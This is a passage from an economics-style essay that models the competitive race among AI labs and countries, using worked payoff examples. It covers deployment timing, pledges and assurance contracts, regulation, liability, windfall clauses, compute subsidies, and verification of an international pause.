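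The cancellation comes from what happens if the lab waits. Tan compares being first with being second, so someone always deploys, at the same time and with the same risk. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability $q$ if the lab holds back, and that otherwise nobody does. Waiting then costs only $qRv$, and the lab deploys if

$$(1-R)P - I \;>\; (1-q)\,R\,v .$$

The right side is the loss multiplied by the probability that holding back is decisive. It is zero in Tan's model because $q$ is 1, which means no lab's restraint can prevent the catastrophe.

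In the example with the \$30 billion loss, the lab deploys only if it is at least 61 percent sure that the rival would otherwise do so. With the \$300 billion loss, it must be at least 96 percent sure. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a lab that has any real doubt about its rival. (These figures still understate the case for waiting, because a lab that holds back while its rival does too may win the prize later.)

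Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive. The contrast holds if the rival is certain to deploy. A lab that believes its rival is certain to deploy has no reason to hold back. If both labs believe this about each other, both will deploy, making their beliefs true.

### Labs that differ in safety

The cancellation also fails if the two systems aren't equally dangerous. Write $R_i$ for the lab's own risk and $R_j$ for its rival's. Even if one of them is sure to deploy, the gain from going first becomes

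$$(1-R_i)P - I + v\,(R_j - R_i) .$$

With a \$300 billion loss and a rival whose system has a 60 percent risk, the numbers are as follows.

| Lab's own risk | Gain from deploying first |
|---|---|
| 50% | \$39 billion |
| 60% | \$7 billion |
| 70% | −\$25 billion |

The loss matters in every row except the middle one. A lab whose own risk is above about 62 percent would rather let its safer rival win. As the loss grows, a smaller difference in safety is enough to change a lab's decision.

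Tan considers a lab that thinks it is the safer one. The last term is then positive, so fear of catastrophe gives the lab a reason to deploy sooner. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and concludes that the labs most worried about disaster may hurry the most. This is a danger if both labs overrate their own precautions. If they agree on which is safer, the same term gives the safer lab a reason to go first and the other a reason to stand aside.

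Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the lab holds back, its equally careful rival takes a little longer, and safety research during that extra time lowers the risk from 60 to 57 percent. The delay is worth \$9 billion to the lab, more than the \$7 billion it would have gained by going first. In Tan's formula, the risk falls as research continues, but he compares the two roles at a single moment, so his comparison leaves out this benefit.

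### Releasing early or waiting for a rival's test

Choi and colleagues consider a less final decision. Two firms can each release a system now, or test it internally for one period and then decide whether to release it. A release reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before it does further harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival enters later.

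Suppose the whole market is worth 1 per period. There is a 20 percent chance that the technology is unsafe, in which case releasing it costs the firms 4.5 in total. The two systems are alike, so either both are safe or neither is, and internal tests always find the truth. An early release then has an expected value of $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$ in the first period and teaches the firms nothing that the tests wouldn't. Together, they should wait. What each firm does depends on the advantage of being first:

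| First mover's later share | Both wait | Release while rival waits | Wait while rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Whatever its rival does, each firm does best to wait at 55 percent and to release at 70 percent, though at 70 percent both end up worse off. At 60 percent, each firm wants to do what the other does, and Choi and colleagues say that fear of missing out drives premature release in this case.

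Firms are more likely to release prematurely when their systems are more similar. Suppose the first mover keeps 65 percent of the market. Both firms can still settle on waiting if the two systems' risks are independent, but both release if the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. In that case, a firm with a safe system is sure to face a safe competitor later, so it gains more by getting established first.

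Similarity can also have the opposite effect, because a firm can learn from its rival's release. With the loss changed to 5, the first mover's share to 55 percent, and internal tests catching only 85 percent of unsafe systems, the two firms together expect 0.60 if one releases early. They expect only 0.52 if both wait, because both may later release a dangerous system that passed its tests. But neither goes first, because the first mover would get 0.24, less than the 0.26 it gets if both wait, while its rival would get 0.36. The early release is like a discovery under the best-shot rule, because one firm bears the burden and everybody learns the result.

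This delay lowers the firms' joint profit but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, it is generally best if neither firm releases early. Their argument for learning by release also requires that people can stop and survive a disaster, since no one could learn from a rival's release that killed everyone.

### A prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

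In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In an assurance game, each side races only if it expects the other to race. Choi and colleagues' table contains both, with an assurance game at 60 percent and a prisoner's dilemma at 70 percent. People who argue about international AI policy often treat which game applies as a fact about the technology. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes critics of a moratorium on superintelligence as arguing from the prisoner's dilemma. It replies that racing isn't always the dominant strategy and that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest.

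The title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from RAND, an American research organisation, seems to place it on the first side. The report models two countries that each develop AI at a baseline or an accelerated speed. One of them is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most important tasks. The country that reaches it gets $A$, and the other gets $B$. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to $x$. If either country accelerates, each loses $v$.

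Take $A = 100$, $B = 20$ and $x = 0.2$. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | $36 - v$ |
| Accelerate | $84 - v$ | $60 - v$ |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24, whatever $v$ is, because the rival has already made the danger unavoidable. This is the same cancellation as in Tan. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating gains 24 but loses $v$. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when $v$ is below 24 and an assurance game when it is above. In general, the threshold for $v$ is $(0.5-x)(A-B)$, so the model behind RAND's title allows for both games.

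If the country thinks that its rival will stay at baseline with probability $p$, it should do the same when

$$p\,v \;\ge\; 24 .$$

This is the central rule for a safety investment, with $p$ as the probability that restraint is decisive and 24 as what a country gives up by showing restraint. A country needs to be 60 percent confident in its rival when $v = 40$, and even complete confidence is not enough when $v = 10$.

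The case for an assurance game usually starts from a choice between building superintelligence and leaving it unbuilt. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A side that builds it first gets a prize $W$ if it works, and the other side loses $\ell$. With probability $R$, it causes a catastrophe that costs both sides $v$. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. With $W = \ell = 10$ and $v = 90$, the payoffs are:

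| Risk of catastrophe | Neither builds | Build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second an assurance game. The change comes at

$$R = \frac{W}{W+v} ,$$

which is 10 percent here. If the catastrophe were only as bad as the prize is good, it would come at 50 percent.

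This formula does not include $\ell$, the harm from a rival's victory. A government that dreads its rival's success can therefore still be in an assurance game, but it will need to be more confident that its rival will refrain. At a 20 percent risk and a harm of 10, it should refrain if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If the harm were 50, it would have to be at least 71 percent sure.

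So the two sides of the dispute use much the same model and disagree mainly about the size of the risk and the stakes. Players in the same race can also be in different games. A government might count the loss of its whole population as many times worse than losing the race. A company that could win \$1 trillion and has \$500 billion to lose is in a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 67 percent. Knowing that states are in an assurance game therefore doesn't help much in predicting what their companies will do if left alone.

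Rivals also have options besides racing and restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

In neither table can the countries respond to each other's choices. Abraham and colleagues add this by having them choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both stay at baseline unless one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. In the prisoner's dilemma with $v = 10$, if we ignore what the countries earn from AI before AGI, a country that accelerates first gains only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts. If the chance of that is below 42 percent, the country does better by staying at baseline. The countries can then sustain restraint, which they couldn't do if they played only once.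 Abraham and colleagues point out that this requires each country to be able to detect what the other is doing.

Tan replies that RAND's model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The distinction is fair, but a rival that is already racing won't necessarily deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing firms can still have a pacing equilibrium available, provided that capability isn't too far ahead of safety.

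Their model also suggests that whether the firms face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how quickly they can see each other's progress. With no lag, the choice between permanent racing and permanent pacing is not a prisoner's dilemma. Below the lower cutoff, the firms prefer to race together, so only the public has reason to object. Between the cutoffs, they are in something like an assurance game. But if the hazard is 0.7 and each firm can hide its progress for 0.5 units of time, joint pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and joint racing 0.37, while a firm that cheats as its rival paces gets 0.43. The delay alone turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, since the danger and the prize are unchanged.

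## Rules, pledges and contracts that change which efforts count

A lab in a race pays for another unit of safety when

$$v \times \Pr(\text{the unit is decisive}) \;\ge\; c + P \times h(g) .$$

Governments or cooperating labs can change every term of this condition. Liability raises $v$, subsidies lower $c$, and sharing the prize lowers $P$. An agreement that binds several labs can make each lab's choice decisive and remove the competitive disadvantage. But a badly placed rule can leave AI less safe than no rule.

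### Refunds and bonuses

With a refund, a lab pays $c$ only if the joint effort succeeds, so it can't waste its money on a failure. Barbieri and Malueg (2009), in *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game*, study refundable pledges when nobody knows the threshold. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero up to some maximum, lab $i$ should pledge

$$s_i = \tfrac12\,(v_i - \text{what it expects the others to pledge}),$$

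or nothing if that is negative.

Suppose three labs each value safety at 8 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 30. In equilibrium, each lab pledges 2, and the total of 6 gives a 20 percent chance of safety. Without the refund, they would spend nothing, because each unit spent would add only a 1 in 30 chance of gaining something worth 8. The refund also removes the zero-contribution equilibrium, since a lab that expected nothing from the others would pledge 4. Barbieri and Malueg prove that the equilibrium is unique.

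It is also inefficient, because the three labs would pledge a total of 12 if they decided jointly, for a 40 percent chance. Adding labs barely helps. When each lab decides separately, the total is $nv/(n+1)$, which never reaches 8, the value of safety to a single lab. If one lab's valuation rises from 8 to 12, its pledge rises from 2 to 5, while the other two labs cut theirs to 1 each.

A refund works only if somebody can tell whether the total is enough before anyone spends the money. That is easy for a shared testing centre with a quoted price, but much harder for alignment research, which labs may discover is insufficient only after paying for it. This kind of contract is better suited to restraint, because labs that agree to delay a release give up nothing until the agreement takes effect.

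Even with a refund, a lab that expects another to refuse has no particular reason to sign. The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) proposed what he called a dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser promises a small bonus to everyone who signs if too few others do. In the 12-unit game, the organiser could ask each of the three labs for 4 units and offer those who sign a bonus of 0.5 if any lab refuses.

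| The lab's choice | Both others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 4 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better in both columns, so all three sign and the organiser never pays the bonus. This argument holds only if the contract needs every signature. If two were enough, a lab that expected the other two to sign would rather let them pay. The organiser also has to know roughly what safety is worth to each lab. A lab that values it at 3 won't pay 4, and its refusal would leave the organiser owing bonuses to the other two.

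The same kind of contract can help when the safety threshold is uncertain. With a standard deviation of 4, no lab invests on its own. But the contract could require 17.3 units, the total the labs would choose jointly, and bind them only if all three sign. Each lab would then know that its signature is needed, even though nobody knows the real threshold. If the other two sign, a lab's own signature raises the chance of safety from almost zero to 91 percent, which is worth 7.3 to that lab, more than the 5.8 it would have to invest.

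Requiring every lab to sign makes each signature decisive, but it also gives each lab a veto. If each lab independently has a 95 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 77 percent with five labs and 60 percent with ten.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

In a race, a joint pledge also removes the term $P \times h(g)$. In the earlier example of two tied labs, adding a unit of safety was worth 2 to a lab but reduced its expected winnings by 4.0, so neither lab would add one alone. If both pledge to add a unit, neither loses ground and each also benefits from the other's unit, so each gains about 4.

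A pledge's effect depends heavily on its conditions. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition roughly tracks how much a lab would give up for safety, since a lab that is far ahead loses little by pausing. But two evenly matched labs with the same policy would both keep going, however much each wanted the other to stop. Neither policy gives the other lab a reason to pause, whereas a promise to pause if the rival pauses would.

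That kind of promise may never bind anyone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes an earlier Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is true if one lab is sure to refuse, because its refusal alone stops the pledge from taking effect, whatever the others sign. With five labs, the pledge could instead take effect once four had signed. Each of the four willing labs would then be decisive again, though they would have to accept whatever danger and competition came from the fifth.

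### After the call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, but neither commitment requires the company to slow down alone.

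METR, an outside nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, soon concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had access to the company's internal data and staff. Amodei published his essay while METR was still doing this work, so the result is weak evidence about whether the essay changed anything.

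The report shows a difficulty with using openness to reassure rivals, because evidence that would help a rival trust Anthropic could also help that rival overtake it. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it. He announced several measures. Tech Trenches describes them, as does Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that reproduces his own summary.

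| Measure | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start of the main training run for Anthropic's next model | Delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, by the company's account |
| Use of a new frontier model for capability research | Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days, with safety work exempt |
| General release of some newer models | On hold until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse |
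| A wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab | A proposal to Congress |

The first three are unilateral, and only the fourth would bind rivals. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic did report a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic accepts that there was some delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, and Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

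Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's calibration, if one of three otherwise level labs arrives six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls only from 33.3 to 31.1 percent. Either Amodei thinks the contest is much more sensitive to delay than Gan assumes, or the delay hurt Anthropic less than he suggests. A delay in starting a training run may also lead to a smaller delay in finishing the model.

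Amodei has another argument for acting first. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's precautions attracted them. Other companies then become much more interested in those precautions. If good researchers prefer careful employers, a developer that invests in safety regains some of the capability it gives up, which reduces its competitive disadvantage. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example also draws rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that its precautions are still inadequate.

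By contrast, the proposed wait would apply to all frontier labs, so none would fall behind another lab under the same law. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that such rules favour incumbents with large legal departments and that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulator honest. These are drawbacks even if the proposal slows the race as intended.

A limit on speed also needs a measure of speed. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved over time and proposed it as a shared measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's figures cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A lab could therefore stay within a limit based on these figures and still make its models more capable through later training.

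### Minimum standards for two parties

A minimum safety standard removes a lab's choice about whether to reach that level, and it can also change how much other companies' efforts matter. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a creator that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The creator first brings the system to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. They share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety.

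Suppose each unit of final safety brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. (In the full model they bargain over the split.) Without regulation each adds 1. Their payoff formulas then give these results:

| Minimum for the creator | Minimum for the final product | Creator adds | Final safety | Creator's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
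|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| None | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, a rule that seems too weak to do harm lowers safety from 2 to 1.6. The creator knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 whatever happens, so the creator's first units of effort no longer affect the final product. The creator stops investing and leaves the specialist to provide all the safety effort.

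This happens in the example with any minimum between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the creator prefers to keep investing. At exactly 2, the specialist meets the minimum alone and earns nothing. Above 2, the creator has to contribute, or the specialist would abandon the product. A strict rule on the specialist therefore raises safety, but the creator takes all the profit.

Everyone is better off in the last row. Each company gains from the other's effort, and neither would invest that much unless it knew the other had to. The two minimums work like an enforceable promise between them. Laufer and colleagues find the backfiring effect in many settings, as long as the creator would invest something without regulation and the specialist would make a profit.

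*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) finds instead that a minimum standard raises investment in safety, whether it applies to the one provider or to the several competing firms that use its AI model. Its author, Nikita Tsoy, attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of competition between specialists.

Competition between the firms helps safety in Tsoy's model because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Leaving out the fee for using the AI model, consider two firms that sell moderately similar products. If one cuts its unit costs from 0.4 to 0.3, its profit rises by 0.028, but 0.006 of that comes from the other firm. The first firm counts the whole 0.028 as a gain, so it invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates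 don't give it the full value of a safer AI model.

Firms in Tsoy's model can have many accidents and stay in business, and the paper explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The paper supports the idea that ordinary competition will reduce bad advice and offensive output, but it doesn't contradict the race models, in which a careful lab's customers are in as much danger as everyone else. In Tsoy's model, strict standards lower profits and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

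### Making labs pay for the harm

Liability raises $v$ by adding other people's losses to the developer's own. Suppose an accident would cost a developer \$2 billion and outsiders \$20 billion, and a \$100 million safety project would make it one percentage point less likely. The project is worth \$20 million to the developer without liability and \$220 million with full liability, so full liability makes it worth funding.

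Liability changes a company's incentives much less when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. In the earlier example of a catastrophe that would cost the world \$100 trillion and one company \$500 billion, the company already stands to lose everything it has. If a court ordered it to pay the rest, it would have no money left, and courts might not survive the catastrophe. Liability for past harm therefore works best for accidents that companies survive. To influence decisions that could lead to a larger catastrophe, a government would have to charge for the risk beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance or fines for dangerous conduct even when it causes no harm.

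It is also unclear who should pay for an accident. If a specialist adapted the AI model badly, the model's creator may have had little control over what happened. In an extension of Tsoy's model, making the AI provider liable leads to much the same results as leaving the costs with the firms that use the AI. A US government task force is considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

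### Sharing the prize

Liability increases what a catastrophe would cost a lab. Developers can also make losing the race less bad by signing a windfall clause, a promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. If the winner donates a share $\tau$ of the prize, winner and loser benefit equally from the donation, so only the remaining $1-\tau$ depends on who wins.

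Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Without a clause, the leader can choose only 0.3 of full safety without falling behind. Suppose also that a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to each team, whichever team gives it.

| Share donated | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
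| 80% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader gains from giving away 80 percent of the prize because doing so makes it much more likely that there will be a prize. The runner-up then has too little to gain from overtaking, so the leader can choose full safety.

The clause has no effect at an exact tie in this model unless the winner donates everything, because either team could still take all that remains with the slightest advantage. This again follows from assuming that luck plays no part. In the race with luck, donating half of a prize of 100 cuts the price of safety at a tie from 4.0 to 2.0. In Gan's calibration, lowering the prize from 50 to 25 percent of everything the labs have at stake reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent.

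A team with a lead of 1 or more has no reason to sign, because it is already completely safe and an 80 percent donation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.68. The paper proposes that the clause take effect only if all competitors sign, so that team's refusal would block it. Still, the paper finds that firms would often all agree to a wider range of clauses once they know each other's capabilities. Firms that sign early would also rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. It is more doubtful that the winner would pay, since a company with that much money and such powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

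### Cheaper computing power

A government can also change the price of computing power, which labs use for both safety and performance. Lowering that price makes both safety research and the race cheaper, and Jensen and colleagues work out which effect is larger.

In their model, a 1 percent increase in the computing power a lab spends on safety raises its safety by $\alpha$ percent. Safety here means the odds against the lab causing a disaster. The same increase in computing power for performance raises performance by $\beta$ percent. Each 1 percent of extra performance then lowers safety by $\theta$ percent, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. If a lab buys 1 percent more for both purposes, its safety changes by $\alpha - \theta\beta$ percent. For identical labs, dearer computing power therefore makes the world safer exactly when

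$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta} .$$

Suppose two labs are each 80 percent safe, so the world is 64 percent safe, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. Prices fall, so both labs buy twice as much for each purpose.

| $\theta$ | Each lab's safety afterwards | The world's safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 59% |

A tax on chips would help in the second row and cause harm in the first. Nobody seems to have measured $\theta$ for the kinds of danger that matter most, and it could differ between them.

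The effect of subsidising only one lab is harder to predict. If the subsidy is large enough, the other labs can't compete, and the favoured lab can use its cheap computing power to become almost completely safe. But a small subsidy may only help a lagging lab catch up and intensify the race. Jensen and colleagues find that it is better to subsidise the more productive lab when performance makes safety much harder, which they think is probably the case, and the less productive lab when performance makes safety only a little harder.

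The model gives a similar result for a lab that is more worried about safety, meaning one that believes safety takes more work to achieve. Subsidising that lab usually helps if it is much more worried than its rivals, but often makes the world less safe if it is only slightly more worried. The model assumes that the size of the prize doesn't depend on how capable the winner's system is. If it did, a favoured lab might keep spending on performance after its rivals had fallen away.

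A subsidy for safety work alone would lower $c$ without making performance cheaper. But the same chips serve both purposes, so somebody has to check how the lab uses them. Jensen and colleagues also mention a private alternative from earlier work by Stafford and Trager. If two rivals aren't too close in capability, the leader may gain by persuading the laggard to leave the race in return for some of the leader's technology.

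### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with chemical weapons, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee reviews the results.

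The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies and the government set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would "aim" to have the board committees meet by that same day. Most of these commitments were therefore still unfulfilled two months after the signing.

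The accord doesn't cover how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. It could reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. But if every lab raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 10 percent, the risk in his calibration would fall only from 75 to 67.5 percent. Labs would react to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50 to 59 percent. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk would be 5 percent.

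Audits might help more than Gan's model implies, because the model leaves out their effect on each lab's confidence that the others will contribute. In the 12-unit game, a lab had to be about 71 percent confident that each of the other two would contribute before it was willing to contribute its own share. A credible audit could provide that confidence. However, the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and a lab can't be reassured by results it never sees. The companies could share results at their regular meetings, although Gan notes that meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

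### Checking another country

A shared rule for American labs doesn't bind their foreign rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a rule similar to Amodei's proposed wait, under which researchers in the leading country may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old. For that country alone, the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent. If a second country keeps racing, the rule raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the other country time to catch up and build dangerous systems of its own.

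An agreement between the United States and China would avoid this if each could check that the other was complying. Under one plan, by the AI Futures Project, both countries would declare their computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited facilities.

Gan asks how much checking is enough. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't find out in time. A country that the other catches in time gets 1.0, because the other restarts its own programme. Cheating and complying are equally good when the chance of detection is $d$, with

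$$1.0\,d + 3.2\,(1-d) = 2.5 ,$$

so a 32 percent chance is enough to deter cheating. That is surprisingly little, and it works because a pause is already worth much more than a race.

The chance of detection has to be that high while there is still time to respond. If the follower started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. But its stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a programme started later would catch up faster. Inspectors would then have less time, which makes the same chance of detection more expensive. Each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is what it gains from pausing together instead of racing.

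| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, the agreement would last 25.5 months, because pausing together would be safer and so more valuable. The agreement has less time when the countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for the agreement to begin at the original cost.

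These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also describe deterrence, which is weaker than security. A country that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the odds, would have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost 5.2, more than three times what either country is willing to pay.

A very dangerous race can also make cheating harder to deter. The threat to restart the race works only if the other country would carry it out. In Gan's main scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused and lose its position, and the rival can work this out. The threat would become believable only after about six months of joint safety research had made a race survivable enough. At the original monitoring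 cost, the agreement would last only from then until month 10.4.
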